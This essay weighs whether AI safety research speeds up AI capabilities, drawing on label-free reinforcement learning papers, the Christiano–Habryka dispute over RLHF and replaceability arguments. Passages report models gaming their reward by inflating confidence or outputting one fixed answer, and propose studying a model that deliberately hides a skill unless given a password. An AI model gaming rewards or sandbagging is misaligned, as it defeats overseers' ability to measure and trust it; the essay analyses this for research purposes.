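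None of this was technically difficult. The project's code page describes the change as a simple modification of the reward function, and all the experiments ran on eight graphics processors. Researchers had used majority voting to choose among a model's answers since 2022, and in the same year Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own majority-vote solutions. The new step was to repeat the vote throughout reinforcement learning.

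### Training for too long

Label-free training improves a model for a while and then often ruins it. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without labels on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems. Accuracy on unseen tests at first rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then fell steeply. The model trained with true answers kept improving, and the label-free peak was about 75% of the accuracy that model eventually reached.

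After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This earns a perfect score because the reward depends only on agreement among the model's answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when accuracy peaks. A developer can find that point using a small set of problems with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some true labels.

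He and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the TTRL paper, found the same rise and fall with every method of this type they tested. They attribute this to the rewards all reinforcing the answers the model already gives most often. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, training moves it towards always being right, but with those percentages reversed it moves towards always being wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure in the majority-vote method, where a popular wrong answer wins a larger share of the vote in each round.

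Having the model write more solutions per problem corrects only some majority-vote errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error. In the first, the vote goes wrong by chance because the sample is small, and a larger sample fixes it. In the second, the model's most likely answer is itself wrong, so a larger sample only makes the wrong result more certain.

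*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that the collapse also gets worse as the training set grows, because training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. He et al. similarly found that small training sets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. This makes label-free training less useful commercially, because its main attraction is that a company could apply it to a practically unlimited supply of unlabelled questions.

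*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed on maths under a confidence or entropy reward also got worse at coding and general knowledge. Models that collapsed under a majority-vote reward mostly kept those skills, perhaps because they had only learned to put a fixed wrong answer at the end of otherwise normal reasoning.

Some design choices help stop a model from inflating its confidence score. Zhao and colleagues first measured self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model in training was adding an easy, already solved problem to the end of its answers, which raised its confidence score but lowered its accuracy. This did not happen when they used the model in training to measure self-certainty instead.

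### How much of the gain is real?

The reported gains vary with the starting score, which depends partly on the prompt and the test settings. Zuo and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 46.7% on MATH-500 before training and 83.4% after it. Zhang and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 64.8% on MATH problems, and 78.0% after training with their method. The first gain is nearly three times the second. If the higher starting score is the fairer one, though, about half of the first gain had little to do with mathematics.

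*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* acknowledges a related problem. Maths models that had not learned to follow instructions sometimes started with scores at or near zero, which made their improvement look very large. A prompt alone can also produce much of the improvement. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, Zhang and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 32.1% to 50.1%, but putting five worked examples in the untrained model's prompt had already raised it to 46.8%.

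Better formatting can't explain every result. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had already trained a version of Llama extensively for reasoning, and the method of Zuo and colleagues still raised its score on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%. However, they trained it on the test questions, without the answers, so the result shows how far a model can adapt to a known set of problems.

Awkwardly for the field, rewards that contain no information can also raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while true rewards improved it by 29.1. Random rewards did little for the open model families Llama and OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

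Researchers disagree about the cause. The review sets out three explanations:

- A detail of the training algorithm, which limits the size of each update, may favour habits the model already has, such as working through maths problems in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model of similar size managed only 3.8%.
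- Stronger models may benefit from random rewards more than weaker ones do, whatever family they belong to.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, cites experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo 2 trained on exactly the same solutions and random rewards but got different results. So the outcome depends partly on what the model being trained already knows.

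Majority voting seems to work better than random rewards across model families. Zuo and colleagues found that it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random rewards and rewards for agreeing with an incorrect majority had little effect on the same model or harmed it. A correct majority therefore probably provides real information, though Llama's gain was less than half of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 36.7 points.

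Even the real gains may come mostly from eliciting skills the model already had. Zhang and colleagues gave models with and without label-free training many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. With a few attempts the trained model did better, but with dozens or hundreds the untrained one caught up and sometimes overtook it. Training with true answers gave the same pattern. A model that is right more often on the first attempt is still more useful to a company, but label-free training doesn't appear to give it new skills.

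These limits reduce the side effect on capabilities no matter who invented the method. Suppose majority-vote training appears to be worth 5% of AI progress, but a better prompt and other easy substitutes would supply three quarters of its benefit. The method then adds only 1.25%. If safety researchers found it one month before others would have, the side effect is about 0.4 days of AI progress.

### How independent were the groups?

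Six papers in two months are weaker evidence of replaceability than six independent discoveries would be, because the groups had some contact. Lifan Yuan co-wrote both the TTRL paper and the one by Agarwal and colleagues. Because the method takes only a few lines of code and a modest computer, a group that read the TTRL paper in April could have finished a variation on it by the end of May. Researchers who see a competing paper also tend to publish quickly, which makes the publication dates closer together than the discoveries were.

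The entropy reward has a slightly clearer history. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Wang and colleagues with first observing that training for low entropy alone improves reasoning. Wang's group reported this in an April 2025 paper on a different subject and left the analysis to others. At least three papers had taken it up by the end of May, so this one observation may have started part of the cluster.

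A more serious objection to the replaceability defence is that the six groups may all have drawn on earlier safety research. If Burns and colleagues' 2023 paper had inspired them all, the short gaps between their papers would show only that the methods were easy to find after 2023. The references give little support for this. Neither Zuo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues, who published first, cite the 2023 paper. Zhao and colleagues cite it in the revised version of their paper, for the point that people may be unable to evaluate superhuman models, but they take their method from elsewhere. The paper by He and colleagues cites it for much the same point. Shafayat and colleagues open with a similar argument about superhuman performance without crediting it to anyone.

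Mainstream research is a better explanation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that relied heavily on reinforcement learning with an answer key. Zhang and colleagues say its success inspired them. Developers could then download good maths models from Alibaba and free software for this kind of training, so removing the answer key was an obvious next experiment. The first label-free papers appeared about three months after R1 and about 16 months after the 2023 weak-to-strong paper.

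The older ideas also came mostly from mainstream research. Zhang and colleagues trace their method to Grandvalet and Bengio's 2004 paper on entropy minimisation, and He and colleagues trace the confidence rewards to the same paper and to Lee's 2013 work on pseudo-labels. These shared sources explain some of the resemblance to the 2023 confidence loss, even if neither group influenced the other.

Safety research may still have contributed in less visible ways. Semantic entropy, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, came from work on detecting when a language model's answers are unreliable, which many people would count as safety research. The paper by He and colleagues also cites a 2024 paper by Kirchner and colleagues, presumably the one on prover-verifier games, in connection with systems where one model sets problems and another solves them. All this work builds on experience with RLHF,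 which OpenAI's alignment team helped to develop. A world without safety researchers would therefore differ from this one in more than the absence of the 2023 paper.

### From publication dates to lead times

The simplest way to estimate a paper's lead is to suppose it was never released and find the next paper that could have replaced it. Without the TTRL paper, the same majority-vote reward would have appeared about a month later in the paper by Shafayat and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues had already released a closely related one. If the method accounts for 5% of AI progress, a one-month lead gives a side effect of 1.5 days, and a two-week lead gives 0.7 days. The lead would be somewhat longer if Shafayat and colleagues got part of their idea from the TTRL paper.

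Anthropic's unsupervised elicitation paper, which describes training models on their own labels, came out in June 2025, about two months after the first label-free reinforcement learning papers, so it had no lead on the general idea. Its specific method may have had a lead, because it also handles judgments such as which of two chat replies is more helpful. Majority voting, another way to get labels from a model's own answers, works best when there are final answers to compare, and He et al. note that many general tasks have no suitable voting rule.

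Estimates of this kind are biased towards short lead times, because a gap can be measured only if at least two groups found the method. Suppose that out of ten new methods, a second group finds four within a month, and nobody else would have found the other six for two years. The average lead time for the four measurable methods is at most a month, but the average for all ten is almost 15 months. Quick duplication is also most likely in busy topics, and reasoning was one of the busiest in machine learning in 2025. The estimates also leave out failed attempts, which would help to show how many groups were looking.

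The 2023 paper is a harder case, because no other group is known to have published the same experiment at about the same time. The closest is probably the paper on easy training data for hard tasks, but its models learned from correct labels rather than a weaker model's imperfect ones. Nobody applied the 2014 loss to this problem for nine years, but for most of that time no student model had learned enough to make it worthwhile, so the effective delay was shorter.

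Label-free reinforcement learning suggests a rough upper limit for one part of the 2023 contribution. By April 2025, groups that did not cite the weak-to-strong paper were getting large gains from training on unreliable labels. If the paper did not influence them, the field reached a similar practical result on its own within 16 months. For a method that accounts for 5% of AI progress, a 16-month lead would be a side effect of about 24 days, far more than the estimates for the 2025 papers. But the two lines of work solve different problems. A model that votes on its own answers has no weaker supervisor to learn from, so someone who wanted to use a small model's labels might have waited longer for a method.

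A lead of weeks or a few months is therefore a reasonable estimate for a particular training method in a busy field. A lead of anywhere from a few months to two years seems possible for the research question itself, and publication dates can't narrow that range much.

### When AI agents do the searching

Lead times should get shorter where a problem has a clear score and AI agents can run the experiments. Anthropic's automated researchers far outdid two people within days, and another group with a comparable model and the same score could run a similar search. If that search takes a week, a method that accounts for 5% of AI progress has the side effect of advancing AI by about a third of a day, because anyone who misses the original paper can find a substitute almost as quickly as they could test the original.

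Label-free reinforcement learning is well suited to automated search because many of the 15 methods that He and colleagues list differ mainly in their reward formulas. An AI agent could write new formulas, train a small model with each, and compare accuracy on problems with known answers. Mainstream researchers have as much reason as safety researchers to do this, so a safety team's lead on the next formula may last only days.

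The same agents would need someone to choose the problem and the score, and a poor score could waste their effort. An agent told to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 could easily have reported training with random rewards as a discovery. Tests on other models and newer problems exposed the weakness of that result, but more than a year later researchers still disagree about why it happened.

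## What does the dispute over RLHF show about arguments of this kind?

The dispute shows that people can roughly agree on how much a product sped up AI and still disagree widely about how much of the speedup was due to the safety research behind it. Most of the disagreement was about what would have replaced the research, and ChatGPT's success did not settle it. A replaceability defence of weak-to-strong research is likewise more convincing when its defender can name a working substitute than when it relies on nobody else having bothered with the method.

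Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its replies. Paul Christiano led much of the early work on it at OpenAI, where he later ran the language model alignment team. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he says he wanted to study more ambitious ways of supervising AI, all of which needed models that could learn from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical. His first project that year worked surprisingly well, but an early version for language models looked too weak to pursue. A larger team finished its first language-model project in 2019, and colleagues later began applying the method to products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Christiano published his defence of the research two months later.

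### Why Christiano thinks the effect was small

Christiano generally expects safety research's incidental contribution to capabilities to be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, are not trying to speed it up, and work where parallel effort has diminishing returns. He adds that the details of a particular case can overturn this expectation, but thinks critics of RLHF mostly haven't engaged with those details realistically.

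He thinks RLHF was not very important commercially at the time. Training a model to imitate good replies worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then more people would have had a reason to develop it.

In a footnote he added much later, Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess about his own role. He puts himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, but not the top ten. He guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover his work on early language models as well as RLHF, but exclude his colleagues' contributions.

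Christiano also expects part of any speed-up to disappear later. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year now, the field would make up half a year or more, perhaps two thirds, by making the easy improvements it had missed. If the same holds in reverse, one to one and a half weeks of a three-week speed-up would last.

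Christiano told Patel that slower AI development would be good on balance. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably harmful, though much less so than a general acceleration, because it prompted governments to start preparing. He also accepted that making AI do what people want makes it more usable, and so adds to its other dangers. Nielsen (2025) later pressed this point in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A defender of RLHF can agree that it sped up AI development and still think the effect was small.

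### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He thought these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of that to RLHF.

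He also denied that RLHF was about to appear anyway. By his count, a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other capabilities-focused laboratory built its own RLHF system in that time. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument. Anthropic was the one exception, but he didn't count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger language-model team, had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, so an RLHF team there would not have been fully independent either.

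When Christiano questioned the $10 billion, Habryka showed how he could reach it:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 might be $200–500 billion, including what large companies spend internally.
2. Investment can vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on how well products do. Products therefore account for $50–125 billion.
3. ChatGPT would need to explain 8–20% of this to be worth $10 billion, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

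The starting total is doubtful. Another commenter calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, at $900,000 per worker including equipment, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, when each employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely. If that were the whole total, Habryka's method would attribute $12.5 billion to products, and ChatGPT would have to account for 80% of it.

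Christiano mainly objected to this style of attribution. One could similarly credit a large share of AI investment to each of several other causes: the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer. Those shares would add up to far more than 100%.

Two points from the discussion weaken this complaint. First, if a company would have failed had either of its two founders been missing, each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company, and the two impacts correctly add up to twice the total. The reverse happens when two teams publish the same method, because each team's impact is then zero. Second, Christiano pointed out that when independent causes push investment up or down, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there is room for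 a hundred causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². An effect of $10 billion is therefore possible even if many other things also mattered.

### How the estimates meet

Much of the disagreement about money disappeared once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. $10 billion is 2–5% of $200–500 billion, and Christiano said he was probably happy to accept an increase of that size.

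He then estimated that a 2–5% increase in total investment might bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects of ChatGPT's release, he guessed that advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later without it.

Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment does, and so would speed it up three to five times as much. That alone would raise Christiano's estimate from 1–2 weeks to 3–10. Habryka added the rest because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and because he expected the extra investment to attract more.

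| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | Probably accepts 2–5% | $10 billion, or 2–5% |
| Time by which the release brought advanced AI forward | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Part of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

Habryka himself said that the two time estimates were not enormously far apart. The midpoints of their ranges differ by a factor of about five, which is modest for guesses of this kind.

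But both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and the dispute was about RLHF. By Habryka's figures, RLHF accounts for at least half of the 8 to 16 weeks, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. He did not give a figure for the difference, but if RLHF added 10% to the effect, it accounts for about one to three days. The estimates for RLHF then differ by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 80.

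The largest disagreement is therefore about what would have taken RLHF's place, and better figures for AI investment would have done little to resolve it. When ChatGPT's estimated monthly users reached 100 million in January 2023, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. That was reasonable as an estimate of ChatGPT's impact, but the user count was not evidence about whether a version without RLHF would have attracted the same users.

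### Would another method have done the same job?

Two of OpenAI's models provide a partial test of how much reinforcement learning adds. The company fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the replies that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

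Users in the discussion had mixed impressions. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, thought the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002 and was less sure about the step to text-davinci-003. Another had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and ChatGPT clearly better from its first day. Both davinci models started from a newer pretrained model than GPT-3, so RLHF was not the only change since 2020.

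The comparison is a poor test of what would have happened without RLHF research, because the supposed substitute also relied on human ratings. Some of the commenters counted text-davinci-002's training as a kind of reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models therefore shows what the last step of RLHF added, not what OpenAI gained from learning how to collect and use human preferences. A fairer substitute would be a model that had only imitated conversations written by people.

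Average quality may also be the wrong measure. A commenter suggested that RLHF is only slightly better than imitation at producing good replies but much better at preventing bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the bad ones. Habryka similarly argued that earlier chatbots had struggled mainly because developers couldn't stop them from making controversial remarks, while Christiano thought the underlying models had been too weak.

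Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to provide a test of this in February 2023, when it became hostile towards some users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it with the best available alternative to RLHF, and concluded that the alternative did not produce a viable product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done the training badly. For instance, the chatbot repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and an early Google chatbot did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. The question could not be settled from this episode without a reliable account of how Microsoft had trained the system.

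The participants also disagreed about who counts as a replacement. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka objected that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. It is hard to decide whether a replacement with mixed motives belongs in a hypothetical world without safety researchers.

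### The efficiency argument

Before ChatGPT, according to Habryka, Christiano had thought it unlikely that RLHF would have such a large effect, partly because of an efficiency argument. If the lack of RLHF were holding back commercial AI, more capability researchers would be working on it. They weren't, so it probably wasn't. (Habryka warned that he might be misremembering the details.)

Defenders can combine this with replaceability. If a method is valuable, other people will soon develop it, and if nobody else is developing it, it can't be very valuable, so the side effect seems small either way. But a method can be valuable before other people notice, and that is when a safety team can have a long lead.

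RLHF seems to have gone through such a period. In early 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a reaction from the time, recommends the work even to people who care only about capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters had performed as well as one with 175 billion. Few public results could have shown commercial promise more clearly. Yet a year later, Habryka wrote that no independent capability laboratory had its own system.

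Companies then adopted RLHF quickly. By the summer of 2023, *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* described it as the central method for fine-tuning the best language models, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. This is strong evidence against the inference that RLHF couldn't be important because few capability researchers were working on it.

It counts much less against Christiano's claim in the exchange itself that OpenAI's safety researchers had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially and that others would have done so once it did. The rapid adoption fits that prediction. However, these companies had just seen ChatGPT succeed, so their adoption shows that they wanted RLHF and could build it, but not that they would have found it on their own by the same date. Even *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*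 concedes that someone else would probably have invented it. How long that would have taken is harder to say, and the exchange produced no estimate.

I think the efficiency argument was sound for 2018 but not for 2022. In 2018, language models were too weak for RLHF to make much commercial difference, so capability researchers had good reason to ignore it. By 2022, much stronger pretrained models had made it valuable, and most companies were slow to react. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) argues more generally that whether research is good or bad on balance depends on what other research surrounds it.

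People close to the work found such changes hard to predict. Christiano expected some of the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to give interesting results with fairly small versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size. He also expected the first language-model projects to take less than half as long as they did.

These judgments also all came from people with something at stake. Christiano was assessing his own career, and Habryka had spent two years arguing that RLHF was harmful. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* warns that reasoning about such side effects is vague enough to support any conclusion, so researchers will tend to conclude that their own work is good on balance. The same warning applies to a safety team that calls its methods replaceable.

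### What carries over to weak-to-strong research

Christiano's general expectation readily applies to weak-to-strong research, because even fewer people work on it than eventually worked on RLHF. As with RLHF, evidence about particular methods can overturn that expectation.

As with RLHF, it is also hard to find a substitute that safety researchers had no part in. The simpler substitutes for Anthropic's unsupervised elicitation, for example, came partly from one of its own researchers, so they don't show that people outside safety research would have supplied an alternative. The 2014 loss for noisy labels is better evidence because its inventors had no connection with the later safety work.

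The RLHF case also shows a side effect that the share model and the lead-time model both leave out. Most of the weeks in Habryka's estimate come from investors and rival companies reacting to a popular product, and few if any from RLHF making research more productive. A technically minor method could therefore have a large effect if it made a product good enough to release. But this effect depends heavily on timing, and Christiano thought that GPT-4 or its successor might well have caused a sensation if ChatGPT had not.

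In the 2023 exchange, he also said the best argument that his group had done harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all, whatever RLHF itself contributed. Weak-to-strong researchers inside AI companies likewise build skills useful for commercial training, which a substitute for their published methods would not provide.

Three differences from RLHF favour weak-to-strong research. First, it had more existing work to draw on. Its most successful early method closely resembled a published one, whereas most researchers Christiano consulted before 2017 thought that training on human judgments was impractical. Second, no product comparable to ChatGPT depends on it. NVIDIA credits it for part of Nemotron-4's training, but that model did not start a race between companies. Third, its record in production is much weaker. RLHF became standard for chat models,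 while neither of the known trials of weak-to-strong methods on Claude Sonnet 4 showed a clear overall gain.

The lack of a product from weak-to-strong research is weaker evidence than it seems. More than five years passed between the first RLHF project and ChatGPT, and the 2023 weak-to-strong paper is less than three years old. Someone who judged RLHF at the same age, in 2020, would have found no major product and few capability researchers interested in it. The comparison isn't exact, because companies now turn research into products faster and have learned from RLHF to take post-training seriously. These changes should shorten a safety team's lead, but they also make companies more likely to use what the team finds.

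The RLHF estimates also help check whether the earlier illustrative figures are realistic. The nine-day side effect of a method worth 5% of AI progress is larger than Christiano's guess for the effect of all four years of his work on RLHF and early language models. On Habryka's much higher figures, nine days would still be between a sixth and a third of the minimum effect of RLHF. Either way, 5% looks too high for any weak-to-strong method made public so far.

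## If the capability gain is replaceable, is the safety gain replaceable too?

The safety gain from a better training method is mostly replaceable too. If other researchers would have published the same method two months later, people working on safety could also have used it then. The safety gain is harder to replace when the work answers a question that companies have little reason to ask, such as whether a model copies the mistakes that its human raters share.

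### The dilemma

This is the symmetry objection to the replaceability defence. It confronts a safety team with a dilemma:

1. Either mainstream researchers would soon have found the team's method, or they would not.
2. If they would, the team did little to speed up AI capabilities, but it also did little for safety.
3. If they would not, the team may have done a lot for safety, but it also sped up capabilities.

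So the team can't claim a tiny side effect and a large safety benefit for the same method.

The lead-time model shows how far the objection reaches. Let S be the safety benefit of having the method for one extra month, C the harm from having its capability benefits for that month, and L the lead time in months. Then

net effect = (S − C) × L

The lead time changes the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad. If S is 3 and C is 2, in arbitrary units per month, a one-month lead does 1 unit of good and a one-year lead does 12. If S and C are swapped, the same leads do 1 and 12 units of harm. So if others would soon have done the same work, a harmful project does little harm but still isn't worth doing, and a good project's benefit shrinks in the same proportion.

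The formula assumes that both gains have the same lead time. The objection is weaker wherever the two differ.

### If others would soon have found the method

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that mainstream research already supplies much of the safety work. In one commenter's restatement, safety research linked to effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) is small even beside one academic subfield. Capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety work, which overlaps with long-term safety work, so on this argument safety is less neglected than it seems. The commenter accepted both overlaps but doubted their size, because most of the academic areas listed seemed unlikely to matter much for aligning very advanced AI.

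A summary of Nielsen's 2025 talk describes technical alignment work as "market-supplied safety". Customers want AI systems that do as they are told, so companies have a reason to pay for this work whether or not they worry about catastrophe.

Even so, the safety gain can have a longer lead than the capability gain. A capability team that finds a method may keep it secret. Suppose a company would have found the method by itself after two months, but outsiders would have had to wait 18 months for a public version. Publication by a safety team then speeds up that company by two months and outside safety research by 18. (It also helps rival companies, which would otherwise have waited too.)

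Finding a method early can also add less to safety than to capabilities. Weak-to-strong methods matter most for safety once raters can no longer judge what models produce. If a method becomes necessary for safety in 2029 and others would have found it by 2025, finding it in 2023 doesn't by itself make anyone safer in 2029, but companies could use it in products for two extra years. The head start helps safety only if researchers use it to learn when the method fails.

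### If nobody else would have found it

In this case, defenders of the research can't rely on replaceability and have to compare the two gains directly. This is a question of differential technological development, the idea that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

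Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose measuring a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, then checking that safety improves by more than it would have "by default". Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image models are usually better at it, so a method adds something specific to safety only if it improves anomaly detection by more than the usual trend with accuracy predicts, for example by improving it while accuracy stays the same.

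PGR alone can't pass this test. On the standard language tasks, a higher PGR means higher accuracy, so the same number would have to measure both safety and capability.

Measuring both a student's accuracy and how often it copies its supervisor's mistakes could separate the capability gain from the safety gain. Suppose two students each get 20 of 100 answers wrong. One repeats its supervisor's mistake in 18 of those cases, and the other in only 8. They are equally useful on this test, but a supervisor would have more trouble noticing the first student's errors, because the supervisor makes most of the same ones. A method that reduced copied mistakes without raising overall accuracy would be a fairly clear gain for safety.

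### Questions with less commercial pull

Researchers can avoid the dilemma by choosing questions whose answers would help safety much more than they would help a company. Burns and colleagues list two "disanalogies", or ways their experiment differs from people supervising superhuman AI. Both make good research questions, and two more come from the team's other assumptions.

A student model may copy its human raters' systematic errors. A future model will probably be good at predicting those errors, whereas GPT-4 had no practice at predicting a small model's. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency, and it may have made their results too optimistic.

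In a variant of their school-science experiment, they started with supervisor labels that the student could copy exactly, then changed some of them at random. The student's accuracy recovered to roughly the supervisor's but rose no further, so it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. In another test, they made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes, and the PGR varied widely. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, which is an easy pattern to learn, the student learned the errors much faster than it did with a real weak model's labels.

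None of these supervisors was a person. Burns and colleagues suggest having people at a third-grade level supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results look similar. But they also count it as an advantage that their set-up needs no human participants, because experiments then run faster. Anyone who wants quick results therefore has a reason to put off testing human supervisors.

The results may depend on pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining data very probably included science questions like those in the tests, with good answers. If so, the weak labels only had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down. A superhuman model might instead learn its best skills through reinforcement learning, with no human examples to imitate, and those skills may be harder to elicit.

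The AlexNet experiment avoids this problem because its students were pretrained without class labels. Their success is encouraging, but people can sort photographs easily. A closer test might first train a chess model only on poor players' games, let it become strong through self-play, and then use a poor player's labels to teach it to explain or judge positions.

Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. This fine-tuning raised the models' average score across puzzles of all difficulties, but on the hard puzzles alone they did no better than without it, and sometimes slightly worse. Anyone looking only at the average would have missed the failure, and in real use nobody would have correct answers to the hard cases to check against.

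A useful project would therefore try to predict a student's errors on hard examples from very few true labels. Li and Cai's proof suggests that unlabelled data will not always be enough. A related question is whether a reward model with a high PGR stays accurate when another model is trained to get high scores from it. The field's stated plan includes similar work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists tracking whether the techniques fail as capabilities increase and measuring where oversight breaks.

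Burns and colleagues assume that a pretrained model will be highly capable but have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive its trainers. Their results don't cover a model that understands the task and deliberately answers badly. To study this, researchers could train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then check whether training on weak labels brings the skill out without the password. This would still be easier than the real problem, since the researchers would know what the model was hiding.

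### Would companies do this work anyway?

Developers also want models that exceed their labellers. A company selling a medical model doesn't want it to repeat a common misdiagnosis, and a company hoping to automate research needs a model with skills that no person has demonstrated. Unexpected failures also cost companies money. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to work on much of the list above, and a safety team can't assume that no one else will.

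Companies will probably do more about problems they would notice. If a coding model copies a bug that its raters missed, the program may crash and the customer will complain. If raters and customers share a false belief, nobody complains when the model repeats it, and correcting the model may make it less popular. So companies have a strong reason to remove errors that soon become visible, and a much weaker one to look for errors that everybody involved would make.

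The same distinction applies to the other questions. A company can find out whether a training method improves its product without knowing whether leakage explains the result. It will study failures that happen once in a hundred uses more eagerly than a failure that might happen only once and mostly harm other people. Companies have less commercial reason to study uncooperative students than any of the other three questions, at least until such a student causes a loss they can see.

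Hendrycks and Mazeika's signs of a neglected problem fit this pattern. They expect a problem to be neglected if, for example, it concerns rare but very serious events, harms people outside the transaction, or lies mostly in the far future. *Safetywashing* (2024) advises researchers to anticipate which problems will go away as models improve and which will get worse, and to work on properties that do not improve with scale. Copying human errors is a good candidate for a problem that will get worse, since a better model may be better at predicting its raters. But in the results so far, larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors.

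Highly theoretical safety research may be another exception. *When is AI safety research harmful?* suggests that others would plausibly not do this work, so doing it adds to the total amount of research. The theory of weak-to-strong generalization fits this exception only partly, since university groups have produced much of it with ordinary science funding.

### Three projects compared

The table compares a better loss function, a study of the conditions in which weak-to-strong training fails, and a test of whether students copy human errors. All the numbers are subjective estimates. "Total" is the gain, in arbitrary units, if nobody else would ever do the work. "Replaceable" is the part of that gain that people with no interest in safety would supply within about a year. Each project has the same total safety gain, to keep the focus on replaceability.

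| Project | Capability gain: total | Replaceable | Left over | Safety gain: total | Replaceable | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better loss function | 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Study of failure conditions | 4 | 70% | 1.2 | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Test of copied human error | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The loss function is easy to replace because researchers can score alternatives clearly, draw on a large older literature and, since 2026, use AI agents to search for alternatives. Its safety gain is slightly less replaceable than its capability gain, because a company that developed its own version might keep it secret or never try it on safety tasks.

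Companies will study some failure conditions for their own products, but they have less reason to publish what they find or to look for rare failures. The test of copied human error needs human participants and questions to which people reliably give the same wrong answer. That makes the test slow, and a company might learn little it could sell. The test could still lead to better training, so its capability gain isn't zero.

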